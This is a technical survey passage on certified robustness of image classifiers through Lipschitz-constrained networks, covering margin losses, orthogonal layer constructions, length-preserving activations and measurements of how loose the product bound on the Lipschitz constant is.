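Training with many classes remains difficult even with EMMA. Hu and colleagues trained on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a target radius of 1. Going from 100 classes to all 1,000 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%, but lowered both the clean and the certified accuracy of the EMMA-trained network by about 30%.

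### Losses for networks with a fixed constant

Many later networks consist of layers whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, whatever their weights. The product bound is then known before training begins, so the loss is used only to enlarge the margin. Brau and colleagues describe two losses for this setting.

The simpler one is the hinge loss,

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon-\text{margin}\bigr).$$

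The hinge loss is zero once an image has a certified radius of $\varepsilon$ and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The example image has a hinge loss of 0 for a target of 0.5 and 0.83 for a target of 1. This avoids wasted effort on images that are already certified. But the loss doesn't push radii beyond the target, so training images may end up just past it, and new images with slightly smaller margins will miss it. The obvious fix is to use a larger $\varepsilon$ for training than for testing.

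The hinge loss also relies on $L$ being fixed. If training can shrink the network's product bound, scaling the last layer down to zero sends the margin, $L$ and the loss on every image to zero. The cross-entropy versions do not have this flaw, because their loss on a constant function is still the logarithm of the number of classes.

Prach and Lampert introduced the other loss in 2022. It subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct logit, divides all logits by a temperature $t$, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by $t$:

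$$t\cdot\text{CE}\!\left(\frac{F(x)-m\,e_y}{t},\ y\right),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Lowering the correct logit by $m$ has the same effect as raising all the others by $m$, so with $m=\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ and $t=1$ this is the Lipschitz-margin loss with a constant $L$.

The temperature determines how the pressure to widen margins is spread over the images. For the example image with an offset of 1.414, the upward push on the correct logit is 0.09 at $t=0.25$, 0.43 at $t=1$ and 0.61 at $t=4$. As $t$ goes to zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss, which is zero for images past the target. At high temperatures the softmax probabilities are nearly equal, and every image gets almost the same push regardless of its margin. Training then keeps widening margins that are already wide, to the detriment of images close to the boundary. According to Brau and colleagues,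 higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy more, though they give no figures for either effect.

Dividing the logits of a network with Lipschitz constant 1 by a temperature $t$ gives a network with Lipschitz constant $1/t$. The temperature therefore restores the scale that the hard constraint on the layers had removed, as a setting the user chooses.

### Rewarding the radius, and logit annealing

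Instead of changing the logits, a loss can add a separate reward for robustness. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, reward the certified radius itself. For each correctly classified image, they take the ratio of the logit gap to its Lipschitz constant against every rival, and combine these ratios with a smooth version of the minimum:

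$$-\frac1t\log\sum_{i\ne y}\exp\!\left(-t\,\frac{F_y(x)-F_i(x)}{L_{yi}}\right).$$

The training loss adds a weighted, decreasing function of this quantity to the cross-entropy. The smooth minimum is never larger than the certified radius, and the difference is at most $\log(C-1)/t$ for $C$ classes. In the example with $t=5$, the smooth minimum is 0.676 and the certified radius is 0.707. All the rival classes contribute to its gradient, not only the closest. Because it consists of ratios, doubling the last layer leaves it unchanged. Fazlyab and colleagues also replace the product bound with a tighter estimate of each $L_{yi}$, because a loose estimate would regularize the network more than necessary.

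For networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the margin alone can replace the ratio. Singla and colleagues (2022) subtract $\gamma$ times the margin from the cross-entropy whenever the margin is positive. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, criticize this reward because its gradient jumps at the decision boundary, where the reward switches on, and because it comes to dominate the loss. As an image's margin grows, the gradient of the cross-entropy fades, while the reward's gradient with respect to the margin keeps magnitude $\gamma$.

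Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has limited capacity and cannot widen all its margins at once. To support this, they prove that, with high probability, the average margin loss on the training images is at least the network's true error rate minus two terms, one for the network's flexibility and one for sampling error. They bound the flexibility by $L/\tau$ times the average length of an input, where $\tau$ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero.

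For images this bound is too weak to support the argument. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of about 28, so with $L=1$ and $\tau=1$ the bound on flexibility is around 28, but the flexibility of a loss that runs from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. The underfitting that both Ono and colleagues and Hu and colleagues ran into is better evidence for limited capacity.

The logit annealing loss starts from the loss with offset and temperature and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as an image becomes safe:

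$$-t\,(1-p)^{\beta}\log p,$$

where $p$ is the softmax probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature. Lai and colleagues took the factor from the focal loss, an earlier modification of cross-entropy. With $\beta=2$, for example, an image with $p=0.5$ keeps 25% of its loss and one with $p=0.9$ keeps 1%. Most of the pressure then falls on images whose margins are still small or moderate.

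On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the margin reward added and 0.284 with annealing. The variance was 0.073, 0.100 and 0.080 respectively. As intended, the reward spread the radii out much more, while annealing raised the radius of the typical image.

Lai and colleagues tested the loss on LiResNet and on BRONet, their own network of orthogonal layers. The LiResNet baselines presumably used EMMA, the loss that came with that architecture. Each cell gives the accuracy without and with annealing, first on clean images and then certified at three radii:

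| Network and dataset | Clean | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (medium), CIFAR-10 | 80.5 → 81.2% | 68.9 → 69.7% | 56.3 → 55.6% | 42.7 → 40.7% |
| BRONet (large), CIFAR-10 | 81.0 → 81.6% | 70.2 → 70.6% | 57.1 → 57.2% | 43.0 → 42.5% |
| BRONet (large), CIFAR-100 | 53.6 → 54.3% | 40.2 → 40.2% | 28.6 → 29.1% | 19.2 → 20.3% |
| BRONet, ImageNet | 48.8 → 49.3% | 36.4 → 37.6% | 25.8 → 27.9% | 17.5 → 19.6% |
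| LiResNet, ImageNet | 47.3 → 47.8% | 35.3 → 36.6% | 25.1 → 26.7% | 16.9 → 18.7% |

On ImageNet, annealing helped in every column, by up to about two points. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius, by two points on the medium network. A plausible reason is that annealing puts less pressure on images with wide margins, which are the ones that count at large radii. The drop is not inevitable, however. When Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet on CIFAR-10 with four million additional images from a generative model, annealing raised certified accuracy at the largest radius from 53.1% to 54.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 86.7%.

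## Orthogonal layers and activations that preserve length

A margin loss increases the numerator of the certified radius, but the radius also depends on how close the product bound is to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Researchers have therefore looked for layers whose combined norm equals the product of their individual norms, and for activation functions that don't reduce the slope those layers allow.

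### When the product bound is exact

Take a layer $W_1$, then ReLU, then a layer $W_2$. Near any given input, ReLU amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and zeros. A small perturbation in the direction of a unit vector $v$ therefore grows by the factor

$$\|W_2DW_1v\|\ \le\ \|W_2\|\,\|DW_1v\|\ \le\ \|W_2\|\,\|W_1v\|\ \le\ \|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

The product of the norms is exact only if some $v$ turns all three inequalities into equalities. From right to left, this requires that:

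1. $W_1$ stretches $v$ by its full norm, so $W_1v$ lies in the layer's most-amplified output direction.
2. ReLU leaves $W_1v$ unchanged, so none of its nonzero entries falls on an inactive unit.
3. $W_2$ stretches $W_1v$ by its full norm, so the same direction is also the second layer's most-amplified input direction.

In a longer chain, the same perturbation has to meet these conditions at every junction. The Lipschitz constant is the largest stretch over all the patterns $D$ that occur, so the conditions need to hold in only one region of inputs.

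In the example from the first section, the two layers stretched different coordinates most. The bound became exact once rescaling turned the second layer into the identity, which stretches every direction equally. The directions that two layers stretch most rarely align by chance, because two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

A square orthogonal matrix $Q$ satisfies $\|Qx\|=\|x\|$ for every $x$. Every input and output direction is therefore a most-amplified one, so the first and third conditions always hold. A product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm is 1, which equals the product bound. When all the layers are orthogonal, only the activation can make the bound loose.

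The same property helps the certificate approximate the true distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues explain this for two classes, where a single score $F$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. If $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then $|F(x)|$ is at most the distance from $x$ to the boundary. That distance has slope 1 almost everywhere, so wherever the slope of $F$ is below 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance and the gap between them widens. An ideal network would therefore have slope 1 almost everywhere, and each of its layers would have to preserve the length of gradients.

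### The absolute value problem

ReLU breaks the second condition because, during backpropagation, it zeroes the part of the gradient that belongs to inactive units. If each ReLU removes half of the gradient's squared length, ten of them reduce its length to 1/32 of the original.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed how much this costs with one of the simplest functions there is. The absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network computes it as

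$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first layer is the column $(1,-1)^\top$ and the second is the row $(1,1)$. Each has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. Scaling the network down until the bound is 1 halves its slope, giving $|x|/2$.

Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can represent $|x|$ with a product of layer norms below 2, when each layer is measured by the infinity norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Their proof takes a line through the input space and adds the total change in the function's slope along it to the absolute values of the slopes at its two far ends. For a linear function of slope 1, this sum is $0+1+1=2$. ReLU never increases the sum, and a layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm, so the sum is at most $2k$ for a network with product bound $k$. The slope of $|x|$ jumps from $-1$ to 1, so its sum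 is $2+1+1=4$ and $k$ must be at least 2. The sine function also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope keeps changing forever, so no finite $k$ is enough to approximate it closely along the whole line.

They extend the limit to the spectral norm by relying on a claim that is not true in general, that the spectral norm never exceeds the infinity norm. For example, a column of two ones has a spectral norm of 1.41 and an infinity norm of 1. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse) proves the limit for the spectral norm. Suppose all weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network's gradient has length exactly 1 almost everywhere. No step of backpropagation can lengthen the gradient, so no step may shorten it either. ReLU shortens it whenever a unit that influences the output is inactive. Every such unit must therefore be active everywhere,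 which makes the network linear. The absolute value has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear, so these networks cannot represent it. The proof covers every activation that acts on each value separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, such as the sigmoid.

A norm-constrained ReLU network therefore has a tradeoff between slope and nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues saw this in digit classifiers with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz constant capped at 10. On the training images, the ReLU network's slope reached only about 8, while that of a network with a length-preserving activation came much closer to 10. When they tightened the constraint on ReLU networks, more units stayed active on most images. In the worst case, about 10% of units were active on every image and so contributed no nonlinearity.

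Huster and colleagues connected the problem to weak certificates. They trained a fully connected network with 500 hidden units on handwritten digits and penalized the product of its two layer norms. The penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but strengthening it further hurt accuracy on clean images and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Results were similar on training and test images, which suggests underfitting. Adding layers helped only slightly.

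A much larger certified radius was possible on this dataset. For 95% of the digit images, the nearest image of a different class is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance. A function built from distances to the nearest labelled examples, with a suitably small Lipschitz constant, can certify a radius of half that, about 2. Huster and colleagues concede that this function would probably do badly on new images. Their experiment also does not establish that ReLU caused the shortfall, because they did not repeat it with another activation. Anil and colleagues later compared activations on the same dataset, with infinity-norm constraints, and found higher clean accuracy and larger margins without ReLU.

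### Activations that sort

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin and maps $(a,b)$ to $(\max(a,b),\min(a,b))$. Near any input without ties, sorting applies a fixed permutation, so it preserves the length of every small perturbation and every gradient.

A network with one MaxMin activation between two linear layers can compute $|x|$ exactly. The first layer multiplies the scalar $x$ by the column $(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$, giving $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$. MaxMin sorts this into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the second layer, the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, maps it to $|x|$. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the Lipschitz constant of $|x|$.

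To separate the effect of the activation from that of orthogonality, Anil and colleagues used a task that rewards a network for using all the slope it has. The Wasserstein distance between two collections of images is the largest gap that any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can create between its average values on the two collections. A constrained network gives a lower estimate of this distance, and a larger estimate means that the network wastes less slope. They compared real CIFAR-10 images with generated ones, using three-layer networks:

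| Activation | Only the largest singular value held at 1 | All singular values held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.62 | 2.08 |

Each change helps on its own, and together they nearly double the estimate. In a test where the right answer was 1, with 512-dimensional inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks reached 0.49 and MaxMin networks 0.88. Networks that sorted all the activations in a layer reached 1.00, though Anil and colleagues say these are often harder to train.

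They also proved that, on any closed and bounded set, MaxMin networks can come arbitrarily close to every single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The proof uses a version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, so it only has to show that the networks can match any two permissible values at any two points, and that the maximum and minimum of two such networks are networks of the same kind. One linear layer is enough to match the values. Running the two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives the maximum.

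The theorem does not cover networks trained for Euclidean certificates, because it constrains different norms. It requires each row of the first weight matrix to have Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute weights in each row of every later matrix to sum to at most 1. The proof fails for spectral norms because it runs two networks side by side, which stacks their first matrices, and stacking two copies of a matrix with spectral norm 1 gives a matrix with spectral norm $\sqrt2$. Later theory in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also uses the row-length norm.

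Anil and colleagues left the spectral-norm case open and had found no function that their networks could not represent. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found one with a single input and output, a zigzag that rises with slope 1 up to $-\tfrac12$, falls with slope $-1$ until $\tfrac12$, and rises again. They proved that networks whose layers all have a spectral norm of at most 1 cannot represent it with MaxMin or any other activation made of two linear pieces. They propose using the zigzag itself as an activation, with two kinks that the network learns. Networks with this activation can represent every one-dimensional function with finitely many linear pieces and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Prach and Lampert describe the activation as a competitive replacement for MaxMin on image classification, so the functions that MaxMin networks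 cannot represent may not matter much there.

The objection to ReLU-like activations is stronger when one measures perturbations by their largest change to any pixel. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network with infinity-norm constraints and any activation that acts on each value separately cannot approximate the maximum of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 with a worst-case error below $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2d}$. For $d=100$ that is 0.495, barely better than the 0.5 from always answering $\tfrac12$. MaxMin networks avoid this limit, but they need a depth that grows with $d$.

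### ReLU in residual layers

ReLU itself turns out to be less of an obstacle than the plain chain of layers around it. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

$$x\ \mapsto\ x-\tau\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

The same matrix $W$ appears on both sides of the ReLU, unlike in an ordinary residual block, and this keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. For two inputs that differ by $d$, the ReLU outputs differ by $SWd$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The layer's outputs then differ by $(I-\tau W^\top SW)\,d$. The eigenvalues of $W^\top SW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so the eigenvalues of $I-\tau W^\top SW$ lie between $-1$ and 1.

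With $W=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, the layer is MaxMin. If the second value is larger than the first, ReLU is active and the subtraction swaps the two values. Otherwise ReLU outputs zero and the values stay the same. Murari and colleagues use this to prove that networks of such layers can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Their theorem also differs from practice in how it treats the first linear map, which lifts the input to the network's width. The theorem allows any width and depth and puts no separate limit on this map. It requires only that the whole network have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which the product bound may be unable to confirm. Implementations keep the map's norm at 1, and Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover this case. A second theorem fixes the width at three more than the number of inputs and gives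 explicit constraints for every layer. Some of those layers can have a spectral norm above 1, but the network's Lipschitz constant is still at most 1. Neither theorem shows that training would find a good approximation. For functions with several outputs, which classifiers need, the networks can approximate the target, but the results do not guarantee that their Lipschitz constants are at most 1.

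### Building orthogonal layers

Anil and colleagues proved that if a network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 computes a function with slope 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Parseval regularization only pulls the singular values towards 1. Most later methods let the optimizer update an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and compute the weights from it with a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1.

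The table gives six of them. Here $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix whose $i$-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of $\theta^\top\theta$:

| Layer | Formula | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ | Preserves it |
| SOC (matrix exponential) | $I+A+\frac{A^2}{2!}+\frac{A^3}{3!}+\dots$ | Preserves it, up to truncation |
| BRO (block reflector) | $I-2\,\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ | Preserves it |
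| AOL (rescaling) | $\theta D^{-1/2}$ | Never increases it |
| CPL (residual) | $x-\frac{2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b)$ | Never increases it |
| SLL (residual) | $x-2\,\theta D^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x+b)$ | Never increases it |

The Cayley transform $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ and the exponential $e^A$ both turn a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, one with $A^\top=-A$, into an orthogonal matrix. The inverse in the Cayley transform always exists because $x^\top Ax=0$ for every $x$, so $I+A$ never sends a nonzero vector to zero. The transpose of the Cayley transform is $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, and all these factors commute, so the transform times its transpose is the identity. The transpose of $e^A$ is $e^{-A}$, which is its inverse. When $A$ is the $2\times2$ matrix with 1 and $-1$ off the diagonal, the Cayley transform rotates the plane by 90 degrees and the exponential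 by one radian, about 57 degrees.

Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC) truncates the series after 5 terms in training and 12 at inference. Stopping at the fifth power makes the one-radian rotation stretch lengths by a factor of 1.0009. Stopping at the twelfth reduces the error to less than a billionth.

BRO is the layer in BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues. It reflects its input by flipping the sign of the part that lies in the span of the columns of $\theta$ and leaving the rest unchanged. The matrix $\theta$ must have fewer columns than rows, because the columns of a square, invertible $\theta$ span the whole space, which makes the layer $-I$ whatever the weights are. The narrow shape also makes $\theta^\top\theta$ smaller than the layer, so its inverse takes less computation.

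Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced the rescaling method, AOL, which needs neither an inverse nor an iteration. Each diagonal entry of the matrix $D-\theta^\top\theta$ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so this symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Hence $\|\theta v\|^2\le v^\top Dv$ for every $v$, and setting $v=D^{-1/2}x$ gives $\|\theta D^{-1/2}x\|\le\|x\|$. If the columns of $\theta$ are perpendicular, $\theta D^{-1/2}$ has orthonormal columns. Otherwise, it shortens some vectors. For example, two unit columns with an inner product of 0.5 give singular values of 1 and 0.58. Training tends to push the columns apart, so the weights usually end up close to orthogonal.

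CPL is the residual layer from the approximation theorem with $\tau$ at its maximum. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues introduced it in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021). The norm in its denominator usually comes from power iteration and can therefore be too small. If the estimate is 1% below the true norm, the layer's Lipschitz constant can reach 1.04. SLL, from Araujo, Havens and colleagues in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces this norm with the row sums of AOL, which give each hidden unit its own scale and guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 without any iteration.

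A CPL or SLL block has only one layer inside its residual connection. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) derives constraints for residual blocks with several inner layers and bounds each block as a whole. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular datasets, but these results don't show how well the method works on images.

For convolutions, AOL and SOC work directly on the kernel. The other approach applies the Cayley or BRO formula to the small matrix that a wrap-around convolution has at each frequency, which makes the whole convolution orthogonal. The resulting kernel is as large as the image, so implementations apply the convolution in frequency space, with a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training.

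### Updating weights on the orthogonal matrices

All these formulas run on every forward pass in training, and backpropagation has to go through them. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by changing the update rule so that the weights themselves stay orthogonal.

Let $X$ be an orthogonal weight matrix and $G$ the gradient of the loss. Adding a multiple of $G$ to $X$ would generally destroy orthogonality. A small change from $X$ to $X(I+E)$ preserves it, to first order, exactly when $E$ is skew-symmetric. So the method writes the gradient in these coordinates as $X^\top G$, keeps its skew-symmetric part, and moves $X$ by an exponential:

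$$X\ \leftarrow\ X\exp\!\left(-\eta\,\frac{X^\top G-G^\top X}{2}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new $X$ is orthogonal as well. Hu and colleagues combine this with the Adam optimizer, which adds momentum and rescales each entry. Their printed algorithm leaves out the step that makes the final update skew-symmetric, although their formula for the plain update includes it, and without that step the result would not be orthogonal.

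Computing the full matrix exponential at every update would be too slow, but large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the series are enough. The series stops at the second power if the size of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, at the third power up to 0.25, and at the fourth up to 1. Larger updates use the exact exponential. Each update adds at most five matrix multiplications.

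Stopping at the second power stretches lengths slightly, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+a^4/4}$ for a rotation by a small angle $a$. At the 0.05 threshold this is at most two parts in ten million per step, or 0.02% after a thousand steps. To stop the errors from building up, at the end of each epoch the method replaces the matrix $X$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix, $UV^\top$, where $X=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. The method also averages the weights over recent steps. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of $I$ and $-I$ is zero), so it does this by returning to an earlier matrix and applying half of the updates accumulated since then.

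Brau and colleagues know of no update rule of this kind that works on convolution kernels. LipNeXt has no convolutions. It mixes neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in equal shares left, right, up and down, with wrap-around at the edges. The other channels stay in place. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length.

Hu and colleagues support this choice with a theorem. A wrap-around convolution with one channel preserves every length only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign. This is because the kernel has to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it has two or more nonzero weights, some shift makes exactly one pair of them overlap, and the product of that pair is not zero. This argument needs the kernel to be small compared with the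 image, a condition missing from the theorem as printed. Without it the theorem can fail, since on a ring of three pixels the kernel $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ preserves every length.

Each block adds a learned value for every position, multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts some of the channels, and multiplies by $R^\top$. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and the activation. The learned matrix $R$ determines which mixtures of channels are shifted, and it would cancel with $R^\top$ if there were no shift. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. It has the same kind of folds as MaxMin, which equals the absolute value on half of the channels with a 45-degree rotation before and after it. On CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave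 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about absolute positions.

### Memory and speed

The amount of extra computation a layer needs depends on whether it is done once per update or for every image. A Cayley layer computes its inverse, and AOL its product $\theta^\top\theta$, once per batch, regardless of the number of images. After training, one can store the finished weights and avoid computing the inverse or product again. SOC applies an additional convolution to every image for each term of its series, during both training and use, and has no small finished kernel to store.

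In 2024, Prach, Brau and colleagues systematically compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of these layers. Murari and colleagues cite this work as evidence that residual layers of the CPL type compare well with the alternatives in performance and in the amount of computation they need. Brau and colleagues do not rank the layers, because the best choice depends on the memory available, the architecture and the target radius.

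Parameter counts give a rough idea of the differences. In the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues collected, the Cayley and SOC networks had 21 and 27 million parameters, the AOL network had 136 million, and the CPL and SLL networks had 236 million each. All five had certified accuracies between 61% and 65% at a radius of 0.141. The residual layers need little compute per parameter, but the published networks that use them have many more parameters.

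Hu and colleagues also timed training on ImageNet, on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. LiResNet is the residual network from the EMMA experiments. The last column divides the time by the number of parameters:

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Minutes per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 104 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 122 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 8.9 |
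| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 8.9 |

Per parameter, LipNeXt trains about 12 to 14 times faster, partly because it uses 16-bit numbers. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, so Hu and colleagues ran it with 32 bits. BRONet needs complex numbers for its Fourier transforms, and common software does not support them at low precision. Rounding in the 16-bit format affects the orthogonality of LipNeXt's weights and therefore its Lipschitz constant.

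### Where length is still lost

A network with orthogonal layers and a sorting activation still loses length in layers that reduce the dimension. An image classifier needs such layers because an image has far more pixel values than there are classes. For example, a matrix with 512 columns and 256 orthonormal rows maps a 256-dimensional space of inputs to zero. The alignment condition then matters again, because this matrix may delete the directions that earlier layers pass on. Layers that increase the dimension do not have this problem, because a matrix with orthonormal columns preserves every length.

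Network designers therefore try to keep their layers square and concentrate the loss of length in a few steps. In the architecture that Prach and Lampert used for their zigzag activation, every convolution has as many output channels as input channels. To widen the network, they append channels filled with zeros, which preserves length. To reduce the resolution, they stack the values of each $2\times2$ patch as extra channels, which only rearranges them. This would quadruple the number of channels each time, so they first drop half of the channels, which loses length.

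The loss from the last layer is small by comparison. If its rows are orthonormal, the distance between any two of them is $\sqrt2$, so the two certified-radius formulas from the first section give the same result.

LipNeXt's update rule works only for square matrices, so the network reduces its dimensions by pooling. The pooling replaces each channel with the Euclidean length of its values across all positions. This has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the output changes only when that length changes. The values $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ both give 5, although they are 1.41 apart.

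Kinks in the function cause a loss of distance that no choice of weights can remove. The absolute value preserves the length of small perturbations on either side of zero, but it maps $-1$ and 1 to the same number. A network can therefore have slope 1 almost everywhere and still underestimate the distance to its decision boundary. For example, $1+|x|$ equals 1 at $x=0$, which certifies a radius of 1, but it never reaches zero, so no perturbation changes the prediction. Brau and colleagues note that the score equals the distance close to the boundary if the score is smooth there and has slope exactly 1. Farther away, the certificate is exact only if the score keeps falling with slope 1 all the way to the nearest boundary point.

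## Does training make the product bound tighter?

For the ordinarily trained digit classifier in the first section, the DeepFool attack needed perturbations about eighty times as long as the certified radius. A certificate can fall short of an attack in three ways. The product bound may be larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. The true constant may come from a steep region far from the image in question. And the margin may not keep shrinking at its steepest local rate all the way to the decision boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues put all three into one chain of inequalities:

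$$\frac{\text{margin}}{L}\ \le\ \frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{global}}}\ \le\ \frac{\text{margin}}{L_{\text{local}}}\ \le\ \text{length of the shortest successful attack}.$$

Here $L$ is the product bound, $L_{\text{global}}$ is the true constant over all inputs, and $L_{\text{local}}$ is the true constant near the image. The constants are those of the gap between two logits, so the factor $\sqrt2$ drops out. Dividing each term by the one to its left gives three ratios that multiply to the whole gap:

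- the looseness factor, $L/L_{\text{global}}$
- the global-to-local ratio, $L_{\text{global}}/L_{\text{local}}$
- the local-to-attack ratio, which compares the shortest attack with the radius that the local constant would give

A ratio of 1 means that nothing is lost at that point. Only the looseness factor measures whether the product bound is tight.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

The product bound is easy to compute, but the two true constants are not. The usual way to estimate them is to search for places where the network's output changes quickly. If two outputs are five times as far apart as their inputs, the Lipschitz constant is at least 5. Another pair may have a higher ratio, so a search can only give a lower bound.

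Dividing the product bound by a lower bound on the true constant gives a looseness factor that is, if anything, too high. A radius computed from a constant found by search may be too large, so it is not a certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) rejects local estimates for certification for this reason. The same applies to CLEVER, which Luo and colleagues describe. It samples gradient norms and extrapolates to their maximum with extreme value theory. Integer programming can compute exact local constants, but only for small networks.

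Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the local constant by adding random noise to an image 100 times, computing the gradient's length each time, and keeping the largest. The noise had a typical Euclidean length of 1. They used the largest local estimate over all the images as the global constant.

Leino and colleagues ran a more intensive search. They started from a random pair of test images and moved both by gradient ascent for 7,500 steps to maximize the ratio of the change in a logit gap to the distance between them. They repeated this from 100 pairs and kept the largest value. The search as printed does not limit pixel values, so it can end at inputs that are not images, but this is valid because the global constant covers every input. For local constants, they ran 5,000 steps, keeping both points within the certification radius of one test image, and averaged the results over 100 images.

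### A digit classifier before and after margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the ratios for their small digit classifier, once after ordinary training and once after Lipschitz-margin training. The last row multiplies the three:

| Ratio | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Looseness factor | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global-to-local | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local-to-attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |
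| Whole gap | 82 | 1.67 |

In the ordinary network, almost all of the gap came from the product bound. Margin training reduced the looseness factor 28-fold and the other two ratios by much less. The median gap after margin training, measured directly, was 1.72.

Margin training raised the median certified radius 85-fold, from 0.012 to 1.02, mostly because the certificate became tighter. The shortest perturbation that DeepFool found grew from 0.97 to 1.75, so the network became harder to attack by a factor of about 1.8. The remaining factor of nearly 50 came from a certified radius that was closer to the size of that perturbation. After training, the perturbation was only about 1.72 times the certified radius.

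By contrast, adversarial training against the Carlini and Wagner attack gave a network with a local-to-attack ratio above 2.4, worse than after ordinary training. Presumably this is because adversarial training only rewards classifying attacked images correctly, and does not encourage the margin to shrink at a steady rate between the image and the boundary.

The split between the looseness factor and the global-to-local ratio is less reliable than the table suggests. Random noise is a poor way to find the steepest direction in 784 dimensions, and the search stayed close to the test images. If the true global constant of the ordinary network were 400 instead of 100, for example, its looseness factor would be four times smaller and its global-to-local ratio four times larger, but their product would still be about 45. The results of Leino and colleagues suggest that such an error matters.

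### Larger networks

Leino and colleagues measured the constants of GloRo networks with MaxMin activations and of ordinary networks:

| Network | Product bound | Global constant, by search | Mean local constant, by search | Looseness factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 | 390 |
| Digits, GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
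| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 | 61,000 |
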